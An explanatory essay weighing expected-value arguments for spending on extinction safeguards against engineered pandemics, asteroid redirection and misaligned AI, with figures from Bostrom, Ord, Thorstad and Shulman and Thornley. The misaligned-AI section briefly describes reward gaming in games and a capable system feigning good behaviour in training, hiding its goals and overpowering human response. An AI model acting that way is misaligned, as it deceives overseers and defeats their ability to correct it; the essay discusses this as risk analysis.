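# Do small probabilities of human extinction justify standing safeguards? Engineered pandemics, asteroid redirection and misaligned AI

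## The argument and the three threats

Human extinction is the death of every human being. A large enough asteroid could have caused it at any point in human history, but the prospect of people causing it themselves is recent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, traces that prospect to the first atomic bomb test in 1945, when there was some concern that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Nuclear arsenals, genetic engineering and artificial intelligence (AI) have since added other possible causes. Philosophers, economists and scientists disagree about how much governments should spend to prevent an event that has never happened and is very unlikely in any single year.

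Many of those who want to spend more rely on one piece of arithmetic. They judge a safeguard by the change it makes in the probability of extinction, multiplied by the loss that extinction would bring. This is expected-extinction reasoning, and it rests on four premises:

1. Over some period, extinction has a probability, p, greater than zero.
2. Extinction would bring a loss, L, that is very large.
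3. A safeguard would lower p by some amount, d.
4. The safeguard is worth having if d × L exceeds its cost.

The probability in the first premise depends on what people know, so an outcome can have some probability even if it is physically impossible. Physicists now know that a nuclear bomb cannot ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom still counts the 1945 test as a risk because people at the time gave that outcome some probability and had to decide based on what they knew.

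Only d appears in the fourth premise. p sets a ceiling on d, since no safeguard can remove more risk than there is. Against a one-in-a-million threat, d cannot exceed one in a million, whatever the budget. Showing that p is high therefore does not show that any particular safeguard is worth buying, because the safeguard may do nothing, or may create a danger of its own and make d negative.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) estimates that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by AI by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million (0.001 multiplied by a world population of a little over 8 billion). By then Gowers had joined the advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, founded by Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist who had left mathematical research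 to work on AI safety.

"Expected" here means averaged over the possible outcomes. In 999 cases out of 1,000 the mathematicians' work makes no difference to whether humanity survives, and in the remaining case it saves everybody. The 0.1% must also be an absolute change of 0.1 percentage points (pp), such as from 5% to 4.9%. A relative cut of 0.1% in a 5% risk would remove only 0.005 pp, and the expected saving would fall to about 400,000 lives. Gowers supposes the 0.1 pp reduction and doesn't estimate what mathematicians could achieve or what their work would cost, so the example illustrates premises 2 and 4 but leaves premise 3 open.

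### Kinds of catastrophe and the size of the loss

Gowers counts only people now alive. Other writers count more people or consider a different event, which changes L. A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity; Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, set the threshold at 5 billion deaths. An existential catastrophe is extinction, or any other event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) includes a collapse of civilisation with no recovery and a dystopia with no way out, but excludes even new dark ages because humanity could recover from them.

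| Event | Deaths among people now alive | Loss of the future | Expected lives saved, among the living, by a 0.1 pp cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 5 billion or more | Anything from a setback to all of it | At least 5 million |
| Extinction | All, a little over 8 billion | All of it | A little over 8 million |
| Existential catastrophe | Anything from few to all | All or most of it | Anything from few to 8 million |

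The value of L in the last row depends on what is counted. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Such a regime might kill comparatively few people, so L would be small if it measured deaths, but it could be close to the value for extinction if it measured lost future wellbeing. Greaves also points out that humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe is extinction happening early.

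Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, sets out the difference between a disaster and extinction in a lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), with a standard formula for social welfare:

W = E ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt

Here c_t is consumption at time t, and u is the wellbeing it brings. The discount rate ρ reduces the weight of later years, and E is an average over possible futures. S_t equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. In a war or a depression, c_t falls and later recovers. At extinction, S_t falls to 0 permanently, so all the wellbeing that would have followed drops out of the sum.

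The value of that missing remainder is an ethical question. Leigh notes that roughly 100 billion people have lived so far and that trillions more could follow. If a trillion people would otherwise have lived, and each counts as much as a living person, Gowers's 0.1 pp is worth a further billion expected lives. Greaves observes that this conclusion follows naturally if the goodness of an outcome is the total wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. The conclusion is much less clear on a "person-affecting" view, which holds roughly that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and that people who never exist do not count as somebody. Some views that give strong priority to preventing suffering may not count early extinction as bad at all.

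The choice of event changes p as well as L. Shulman and Thornley report that Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war in the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5%, fifty times higher. An advocate who multiplies p for the broader event by L for the narrower one will get a product that is far too large. This mistake is easy to make with surveys. The Australian Treasury lecture cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that asked about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so a respondent who feared only the disempowerment would still have raised the figure.

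### Probability per year and per century

A probability of extinction means little without a period attached, and Gowers's example has none. The basic quantity is the hazard rate, h: the probability of extinction per year, given survival until then. If h stays constant, the chance of surviving n years is (1 − h)^n, so the probability P of extinction within n years, and the conversion back, are

P = 1 − (1 − h)^n and h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

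Shulman and Thornley use the same method to convert a 17% risk of global catastrophe per century into a risk per decade. They solve 1 − (1 − x)^10 = 17% for x and get about 1.85%. The yearly risk is about 0.19%. Simple division would give 1.7% and 0.17%, which are slightly too low because a catastrophe can strike in the ninth decade only if the world has come through the first eight.

When a yearly risk is very small, multiplying it by 100 gives almost exactly the risk over a century. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites an estimate that natural causes have a less than 1 in 870,000 chance per year of ending humanity, which comes to less than 1 in 8,700 per century. Multiplication is inaccurate for large risks. A 17% risk per decade compounds to about 84% over a century, whereas multiplying it by ten would give an impossible 170%.

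Shulman and Thornley give reasons to doubt the simplifying assumption that the hazard is constant. The most dangerous years for AI and engineered pandemics may be more than a decade away, though people may also be better prepared by then. The period also affects the cost. A safeguard that cuts the yearly hazard by 0.001 pp removes about 0.1 pp over a century, but only if somebody pays for and maintains it for all hundred years. If a government drops it after ten years, d is about 0.01 pp.

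### Three ways it might happen

Killing everyone would be hard, whatever the cause. People live in nearly every environment on Earth, and ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually all of them, leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce, and defeat human attempts to understand and respond to it.

*Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions* (Sagan and Ostro, 1994) describes an asteroid impact that fills the stratosphere with pulverised rock, darkens and cools the Earth and ends agriculture, so that most of the victims die of starvation or disease. Sagan and Ostro were particularly worried that a tyrant, a religious fanatic or an incompetent technician might cause such an impact. A state that can push an asteroid off a collision course can also push a harmless one onto a collision course, by setting off a series of nuclear explosions near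 its surface and checking its path after each. For one candidate, 1991 OA, they estimated that a total yield of only about 60 megatons could cause an impact in 2070.

Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropists, gives the main reply in *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*: such a weapon is slow, conspicuous and indiscriminate, and anyone who wants to kill everybody has cheaper means. The size of asteroid needed is a further difficulty. Sagan and Ostro considered objects about a kilometre across or larger, and estimated very roughly that a civilisation-disrupting impact would kill 1.5 billion people, which is fewer than Shulman and Thornley's 5 billion and far short of everyone. ÓhÉigeartaigh links extinction to something like the ten-kilometre asteroid that struck 66 million years ago, and some scholars think that pockets of humanity would survive even that. A ten-kilometre asteroid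 has about a thousand times the mass of a one-kilometre one and is correspondingly harder to move.

A disease could cause human extinction only if it reached nearly every community and killed or sterilised nearly everyone in it. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of a natural disease doing so. Leigh gives one reason, which is that a pathogen that kills its hosts quickly has less time to spread. Untreated rabies is almost always fatal, and a person with measles infects some 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, but no known disease is both that lethal and that contagious. The fear is that somebody will engineer one that is. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes two routes to the collapse of civilisation, a "wildfire" outbreak that cuts off food, water and power, and a "stealth" infection that reaches most of humanity before symptoms appear. The release could come from a laboratory accident, a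 state weapons programme or a terrorist group. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to weaponise anthrax, hoped to wipe out everyone except its own few thousand members. Even so, a disease that killed 99.9% of humanity would leave about 8 million people alive. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks extinction more plausible if several pathogens, or a pathogen and some other disaster, struck together.

Misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Shulman and Thornley explain that such goals arise because developers train a system by scoring its behaviour, and the score captures their intentions imperfectly. One system learned to pause Tetris forever to avoid losing. Another, trained to reach a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level, still headed for that end after researchers moved the coin. These failures are harmless in a game, but a system that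 could out-plan people would have reason to behave well in training, where developers would otherwise correct it, and to pursue its real goal once it could defeat any human response. Everyone might then die as a side effect. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives the example of a system that remakes the Earth's environment for its own purposes, regardless of whether people survive.

This could happen without anyone intending it. Companies and states racing to develop AI may cut corners on safety, and those who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to deploy a dangerous system. Whether an out-of-control system could kill everyone is disputed. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American, a RAND Corporation scientist argues that this would not be easy. The threats also overlap, since AI could speed up the biological research that makes dangerous pathogens possible.

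### Why prepare before the threat appears

A standing safeguard is a protection built and kept ready before a particular threat appears. Stockpiles, disease surveillance and production lines qualify if they are in place before an outbreak, but a vaccine designed afterwards does not.

Bostrom argues for standing safeguards because trial and error can't protect against extinction. Societies learned to manage fires, epidemics and car accidents by suffering them repeatedly and adjusting, but no one would be left to adjust after extinction. Ord likewise argues that these risks allow no second chances and so call for foresight. Experience suggests that such foresight is rare. Leigh recalls that SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika all gave warning of what a new pathogen could do, yet in early 2020 many rich countries still lacked enough protective equipment and tests for COVID. The costs of prevention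 come early and are easy to see, but if prevention works, people see only that no disaster happened.

It follows from Bostrom's point that protection must work the first time. But it must exist now only if the warning will be shorter than the time it takes to build. Sagan and Ostro expected decades or even centuries of warning before a natural asteroid impact. They concluded that humanity would lose almost nothing by waiting to develop deflection, while developing it early would make a weapon available. By contrast, a new disease can spread around the world in months, and a misaligned AI system that hid its goals until it could win might give no warning. A further problem is deciding how much protection would be enough. This means finding the minimal safeguard set, the smallest group of safeguards that brings total extinction risk below a stated level.

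People who agree that extinction would be terrible still draw different conclusions from the four premises. Some hold that the lost future is decisive, because the people who might yet live so outnumber the living that even a tiny d can justify a large cost. Others, including Shulman and Thornley, think the interests of people now alive are enough to justify much more protection than governments provide. A third group would avoid ruin whatever its probability, so their argument does not need the multiplication. Sceptics reply that tiny or invented probabilities should not guide policy, however large the potential loss.

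## First view: the loss of the future justifies safeguards

On this view, most of what extinction would destroy lies in the future. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the classic argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the 99% war, though he expected most people to think the opposite. Most people would be right if only deaths counted, because with today's population the 99% war would kill about 8 billion people and killing the survivors as well would add about 80 million.

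The reason is how much time is left. Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. Parfit wrote that if civilisation's whole possible history were a day, what has happened so far would take up a fraction of a second. The eighty million survivors of a war that killed 99% of people could rebuild, and their descendants could live through the rest of that history. The comparison with extinction assumes this recovery, because a war that ended civilisation for good would destroy most of the same future.

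Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, quotes Parfit's passage and turns it into a sum:

1. A billion people at a time, for a billion years, would live 10^18 years between them.
2. At 100 years each, that is 10^16 lives.
3. One millionth of one percentage point is a probability of 10^−8.
4. 10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8, so cutting the risk by that much saves 100 million lives in expectation.

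Bostrom calls 10^16 lives the most conservative of several estimates because it leaves out settlements in space and minds that run on computers. Including them raises the figure to 10^52. The astronomer Carl Sagan, quoted in 80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks*, gave a lower estimate of 500 trillion people yet to come. He assumed that humanity would last about 10 million years, as a successful species typically does. On Sagan's estimate, reducing extinction risk by Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point would save an expected 5 million lives.

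The calculation also relies on Bostrom's ethical assumptions that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value does not depend on when somebody lives it or whether that person already exists. From these he derives a rule of thumb for altruists, "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Critics object that the rule would demand extreme sacrifices from the living, or that nobody should act on probabilities as small as 10^−8.

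Ord values the future as Bostrom does, but his argument doesn't rely on such small probabilities. In *The Precipice*, he estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, nearly all of it from human activity. Ord also thinks this danger is temporary, and his argument depends on that belief more than it first appears to. In his view, humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom, but a long and fairly safe future could follow if humanity survives long enough for its wisdom to catch up.

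### The price of a year of life

Bostrom's calculation gives the benefit of reducing the risk but not the cost. Matheny (2007), in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, estimated the cost per life-year saved of a $20 billion system to find and deflect dangerous asteroids over a century. Matheny assumed that humanity would otherwise last 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* did, with 10 billion people alive at any time. Extinction would therefore mean losing 1.6 × 10^16 life-years. If the system halved a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, it would save 8 billion expected life-years, at $2.50 each.

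The same system is now much less cost-effective, because astronomers have since tracked over 95% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across and, very probably, all those above ten kilometres. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, estimates the remaining chance of extinction by asteroid this century at about 1 in 150 million. At $20 billion, halving that chance would cost about $375 per life-year.

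Newberry also estimated the cost-effectiveness of the search itself, which had cost about $600 million. Before the search began, the estimated chance of a ten-kilometre impact within a century was about 1 in 1.5 million. Newberry assumed that such an impact had a 1% chance of ending humanity, that early warning had a 1 in 20 chance of averting the damage, and that 10^14 lives were at stake. On these assumptions, the search cost about $18,000 per expected life saved. The 1 in 20 figure is a placeholder, since nobody has ever had to stop an impact.

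For disease, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, used the formula

cost per life-year = C / (N × L × R).

C is $250 billion, their estimate of the cost over a century of bringing health systems everywhere up to international standards. R is the share of the risk that this spending would remove. They assumed 20% for ordinary outbreaks but only 1% for extinction, because anyone who designed a pathogen to kill everybody would design it to defeat medicine. L is 10^16 life-years. N is the number of extinction-level events expected in a century. Since there has never been one, they estimated N in three ways.

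One was an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford. The median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, and a 0.05% chance that a natural one would. If these are the upper and lower limits of N, a life-year costs between 12.5 cents and $5.

Another estimate started with laboratory research. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific had estimated that American research on potentially pandemic pathogens had a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year of accidentally causing a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to allow for deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four, assuming that the United States does a quarter of such research. They guessed that 1 in 10,000 of these pandemics would lead to extinction, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary". This gives an extinction risk (N) of 1.6 to 80 in a million per century, and saving a life-year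 costs $31 to $1,600.

Their remaining method was to extrapolate from past attacks and wars. Death tolls follow a power law, so each tenfold rise in deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor, which is about three for chemical and biological terrorism. They extended this pattern to attacks that kill 5 billion people, assuming one attack of any size a year and that a tenth of attacks on that scale would end in extinction. This gives an extinction risk of 1.4 in a million per year. Similar steps for biological warfare give 0.5 in a million. With these estimates, the cost is $18 to $50.

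The highest and lowest values of N differ by a factor of more than 10,000, but the cost per life-year is low for all of them. If the same money were spent against outbreaks that kill up to 100,000 people, each life-year saved would cost at least $250,000. Preventing extinction costs so much less per life-year because L is so large, and the main critic of these calculations disputes the value of L.

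### Why a high risk makes the future worth less

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts that future people count as much as present ones and argues that the sums still go wrong. The model in Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* comes from Ord. Suppose that each century of human life is worth v and carries the same extinction risk, r. Humanity gets the value of a century only if it survives that century and all the earlier ones, so the expected value of the future is

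V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At an extinction risk of 20% per century, humanity will probably not last long, so the whole future is worth only as much as four centuries. At 0.1% per century, it is worth as much as 999.

Now suppose a safeguard removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later centuries alone. This century's risk falls from r to (1 − f)r. Every term in the sum contains this century's chance of survival, so every term grows in the same proportion, and the new total is v[1 − (1 − f)r]/r. Subtracting the old total leaves

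v[1 − r + fr − 1 + r]/r = vfr/r = fv.

The value of the safeguard, d × L, does not depend on the risk r. The safeguard raises the chance of survival by d = fr, and survival secures this century plus the expected future after it, which is worth L = v/r. Multiplying the two gives fv. A higher risk gives the safeguard more risk to remove but shortens the future it protects by the same factor.

| Risk per century, r | Cut in risk, d, when f = 10% | Value of surviving this century, L | d × L |
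|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 pp | 5v | 0.1v |
| 1% | 0.1 pp | 100v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 0.01 pp | 1,000v | 0.1v |

Even a safeguard that removed all of this century's risk would be worth no more than v, the value of one extra century. If a safeguard cuts risk by a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the risk is higher. The cut of 0.1 percentage points in Gowers's example is worth 0.5v when r is 0.2% but only 0.005v when r is 20%. Advocates who argue that the risk is very high therefore weaken their own case, unless they add something to the model.

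Thorstad tries several additions to the model. If the risk is 20% per century and each century is worth more than the last by a fixed amount, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth 0.5v rather than 0.1v. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5v. A standing safeguard might also outlive the people who built it. One that removed all risk for N centuries would be worth about Nv, and one that cut the 20% risk by 10% in every century forever would be worth five-ninths of v.

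Safeguards could still be worth their cost. With 10 billion people alive, v is 10^12 life-years. Removing 1% of this century's total risk would save 10 billion life-years, which at $250 billion is $25 per life-year. Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing extinction risk is astronomically better than anything else altruists could do. He allows that it may be quite valuable, and sympathises with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing extinction.

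### Three mistakes in earlier calculations

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) criticises the published calculations one at a time. It argues that Bostrom was wrong to use cumulative risk, the chance that extinction strikes at any point in the next billion years, or 10 million centuries. For humanity to have even a 10^−8 chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must be no more than about 2 in a million, but many people who worry about extinction put this century's risk at 15% to 20%. Cutting cumulative risk by Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point would therefore require an enormous fall in the risk per century, which later generations would have to maintain. People today can mostly affect their own century and those close to it. If they cut this century's risk by the same amount and the risk then stays at 20%, with a billion lives per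 century, the expected saving is 10^−8 × 5 billion, or 50 lives instead of 100 million.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie ignored background risk. They calculated L as if humanity, once saved from disease, would survive for a million years, although AI or nuclear war might end it in the next century. Thorstad splits the total risk, r, into biological risk, b, and all other risk. A permanent 1% cut in b then adds about 10^12 × 0.01b/r² life-years, while a cut that lasts only for this century adds about 10^12 × 0.01b/r. With r at 20%, the prices change as follows.

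| Basis for N | Original cost per life-year | Cut lasts for ever | Cut lasts this century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey | $0.125–$5 | $50–$2,000 | $250–$10,000 |
| Laboratory research | $31–$1,600 | $12,500–$625,000 | $60,000–$3.1 million |
| Power law | $18–$50 | $7,100–$20,000 | $35,000–$100,000 |

(Thorstad's version misprints the lowest survey estimate as 0.005. The upper prices in that row use the original 0.0005.)

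Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities save a life-year for about $100, which is less than nearly all the revised figures. But rich countries often pay up to $100,000 for a year of healthy life, so a government could still reasonably fund safeguards based on the survey or power-law estimates. The revised figures also depend heavily on the assumption that total risk is 20% per century. If it is 1% and the reduction in risk is permanent, the laboratory and power-law figures hardly change from the originals.

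Nearly all these calculations leave out population dynamics and assume that as many people will live as Earth could support. Demographers expect world population to peak by 2100 and then fall. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than 5 in 1965, and the rate in South Korea is 1.1. Thorstad cites a projection by the economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even without a catastrophe. Multiplying 30 billion by Bostrom's 10^−8 gives 300 lives.

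This is the least secure of the three corrections, because it assumes that fertility will stay constant for many centuries. Fertility could rise if families that want many children come to make up more of the population, or if technology makes raising children easier. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling even in the groups where it is highest, and that washing machines and disposable diapers did not stop the decline. Anyone who gives the projection substantial weight, even without being sure of it, must cut the expected number of future people well below what Earth could hold.

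The problem would remain even if humanity settled other planets. The philosopher Christian Tarsney compared spending a million dollars on health now with spending it on preventing extinction, assuming that humanity will later spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light. Preventing extinction was the better use of the money if the risk stayed below about 1.3% per century. When Thorstad assumed that settlers would spend a thousand years filling each new world before moving on, the threshold dropped to about 0.15%.

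### The time of perils

The main reply is that r will not stay constant. Sagan described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation can destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. If humanity gets through this period, the risk falls and stays low. Surviving the present century is then worth far more than v/r, because it brings humanity closer to a long, safe future.

*High risk, low reward* includes a model of this too. The risk is r for N centuries, counting this one, and then falls to a lower level, s. The safe future is worth v(1 − s)/s when it begins, and removing a fraction f of this century's risk is worth

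fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s.

The left-hand term covers the dangerous centuries and can never exceed v. The rest is the extra chance of reaching safety, multiplied by what safety is worth. For a 10% cut in a 20% risk, the results are:

| Later risk per century, s | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
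| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

The same cut in risk was worth 0.1v when the risk was constant, so a short period of danger followed by great safety can make the cut more than a thousand times as valuable. A long period of danger adds hardly anything to the cut's value, because humanity will probably not survive it. Bostrom's full estimate of 100 million lives holds again if the risk falls to about one in ten million per century as soon as this century ends.

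Thorstad does not think anybody has given good reasons to expect such a fall in risk. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, and Ord lists virtues, such as patience and unity, that humanity as a whole might acquire. Thorstad answers that these would have to reduce risk by an implausible amount. Several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a united world would have at most about twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction as each of them has now, which is a large gain but much smaller than the argument needs.

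The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner offers a more precise mechanism. As people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so a society that spent its resources optimally would shift them into safety and drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils but finds two weaknesses in it. In Aschenbrenner's model consumption creates the danger, whereas engineered pandemics and misaligned AI come from new technology, and safety technology such as asteroid deflection can itself be dangerous. Societies also do not spend optimally. Safety from extinction is a global public good, and Bostrom had already warned in *Existential Risks* that markets may supply too little of it.

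Space settlement, another possible safeguard, would protect humanity well against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at only 1 in 10,000 per century. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would be safe from a hostile superintelligence that controlled Earth.

Thorstad deliberately leaves out the argument that advanced AI might end the danger, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. This is a serious gap, because people who agree with Ord that AI is the largest single risk may also think that it will either destroy humanity or make it safe fairly soon.

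Showing that a hypothesis lacks support doesn't show that it deserves no weight. Someone who gives only a 10% chance to a two-century danger followed by a risk of 0.01% must still value the 10% cut at about 16v. Thorstad's objection therefore applies in full only to people who think a safe future is very improbable. But the less likely they think it is, the more the case for safeguards resembles a bet on a small chance of an enormous benefit.

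### People who never exist

Even if all the arithmetic were right, one could still object that extinction harms only the people it kills. The philosopher Jan Narveson defended a person-affecting view of this kind in 1973, arguing that it is good to make people happy but not good in itself to create extra happy people. If that is correct, L falls from 10^16 lives to about 8 billion, and reducing the risk by Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point saves about 80 lives in expectation. The loss of Parfit's last 1% matters only as 80 million more deaths. Thorstad does not rely on this objection, but thinks it could succeed even if the number of future lives is astronomical.

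Defenders of the first view sometimes answer objections too quickly. Millett and Snyder-Beattie point out that most philosophers who have studied the question in depth give future generations no less inherent value than present ones. This is a reply to people who think a death in 2500 matters less than a death today, but not to those who think that all deaths matter equally and that a person who is never born suffers no loss.

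Parfit had a stronger reply, known as the non-identity problem. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so they change which people are born. Suppose a government ruins the soil, and people two centuries later live poorly but have lives worth living. Under a more careful government, those particular people would never have existed, so the policy has not made any of them worse off. If an outcome can be worse only by being worse for somebody, then the government did nothing wrong to them, and few people can accept that conclusion.

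This shows that the simple person-affecting principle fails, but not that creating happy people is good. A defender of the principle can revise it to say that whoever lives in two centuries ought to live well, but that nothing is lost if nobody lives then.

People can also regret the end of humanity without counting the unborn. Sagan mentioned the loss of culture and science, and of the meaning that our ancestors' lives gain from what their descendants do with their work. Somebody who cares about these things has a reason to prevent extinction even if the person-affecting objection is correct. But such a loss does not grow in proportion to the number of future lives, so it cannot support a calculation like Bostrom's.

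The practical reply is to leave future people out of the calculation. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* assumes a population of 7.6 billion with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If everyone died tomorrow, they would lose an average of 32.5 years each, or 247 billion life-years in total. Millett and Snyder-Beattie ran a similar check by discounting future costs and benefits at 5% a year, which gives distant generations almost no weight. With the survey's estimates of risk, saving a life-year costs $1,300 to $52,000, which is within what rich countries pay for health care. With the laboratory and power-law estimates, it costs $190,000 to $16 million, which is more than they usually pay. If distant generations count for little, whether the safeguard is worth buying depends on how likely extinction is.

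## Second view: the interests of people now alive are enough

On this view, a catastrophe that killed most of the people now alive would be bad enough to justify far more protection than governments buy, so nobody has to decide what future people are worth. Governments already pay to reduce their citizens' risk of dying on the roads or from pollution, and they can treat a global catastrophe the same way. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner used the value that people place on their own lives to argue that they should pay a good deal to avoid extinction. Shulman and Thornley have since worked out the argument in detail for the United States.

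### What people pay to avoid a small risk of death

The argument relies on the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is what people will pay for a small cut in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected life saved. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year, and each would pay $1,180 to remove it. Together they would pay $11.8 million to save one life on average, so the VSL is $11.8 million.

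Economists estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or by observing what they do. For example, some people buy smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, and employers have to pay more to fill dangerous jobs. American agencies rely mainly on wage data. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

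The VSL of $11.8 million applies only to small risks spread over many people, and is not the price of any particular person's life. A safeguard changes each person's risk of dying in a catastrophe by very little, so the method suits this argument better than it first seems to, even though the catastrophes would kill billions at once.

### The calculation for the United States

Shulman and Thornley propose that the US government fund a bundle of safeguards for ten years. The bundle includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, measures to make nuclear war less likely, and research on AI safety. The items they price total about $320 billion, but they assume a cost of $400 billion to be cautious. They also assume that the bundle would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points.

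Here, a global catastrophe means an event that kills at least 5 billion people. The world population should stay below 9 billion until 2035, so if everyone is equally exposed, each American has at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such an event. Multiplying that chance by the probability of a catastrophe gives each American's minimum risk of dying in one.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
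| Cut in each American's risk of death | 0.1 pp × 5/9 | At least 0.055 pp |
| Expected American lives saved | 0.00055 × 330 million | At least 181,500 |
| Value of those lives | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07^10 | $646 billion |
| Benefit for each dollar spent | $646 billion ÷ $400 billion | $1.60 |

Several of these inputs are deliberately pessimistic. The $7 million is the bottom of the official range, and 7% a year is the highest discount rate that American regulators use. In the last division, the government also pays the whole cost at the start of the decade, and the benefit arrives only at the end. The benefit still exceeds the cost if we leave out Americans who are not yet born. About 80% of the American life-years saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would go to people alive in 2025, and their share is worth $517 billion.

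Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the cut than 0.1. That multiplies the benefit by five, to about $3.2 trillion, and raises the benefit-cost ratio to about 8 (they say only that it is "over 5"). If the value of a statistical life is $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, the benefit is $8.05 trillion and the ratio exceeds 20.

All these figures leave out smaller disasters that the bundle might prevent and any lives it would save outside the United States. Other countries would therefore have a reason to share the cost. A safeguard that cost $1 trillion for a 0.1 pp cut in risk would be too expensive for the United States alone on the pessimistic figures, but a group of countries could reasonably buy it.

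### How small a cut in risk would be too small

The weakest input is the assumption that the bundle would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Instead of deriving this figure, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine an enormous number of worlds that differ in whatever we are unsure of about our own. They claim that the bundle would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every 1,000 of these worlds, which they call "a low bar". This thought experiment makes the assumption easier to picture but adds no evidence for it.

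On the pessimistic figures, the bundle would still be worth $400 billion if it cut the risk by only 0.1 pp × 400/646, or about 0.062 pp (1 in 1,600). The table shows how this break-even cut changes with the value placed on a life. Its last column compares the cut with the 1.85% chance of a global catastrophe per decade that Shulman and Thornley derive from Ord's estimates.

| How the benefit is valued | Value of a 0.1 pp cut | Break-even cut | Share of the decade's risk |
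|---|---|---|---|
| VSL of $11.8 million, 3% discount rate | $1.61 trillion | 0.025 pp | 1.3% |
| VSL of $7 million, 7% discount rate | $646 billion | 0.062 pp | 3.3% |
| The same, counting only Americans alive in 2025 | $517 billion | 0.077 pp | 4.2% |
| $100,000 per year of healthy life, 7% | $412 billion | 0.097 pp | 5.2% |
| $50,000 per year of healthy life, 7% | $206 billion | 0.19 pp | 10.5% |

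Many American analysts of medical treatments use the $50,000 in the bottom row, and at that figure a 0.1 pp cut is worth less than the bundle costs. Shulman and Thornley reply that the figure dates from the mid-1990s, that nobody has updated it for inflation, and that it never had much justification.

If the danger is as great as Ord thinks, the bundle has to remove only a few per cent of it to justify its cost, which seems achievable with $400 billion. But to achieve the 0.5 pp reduction that Shulman and Thornley prefer, it would have to remove more than a quarter of all the risk from nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI within ten years, mostly through the efforts of one government. If the decade's risk were 0.05% instead of 1.85%, even removing all of it would not justify the cost on the pessimistic figures.

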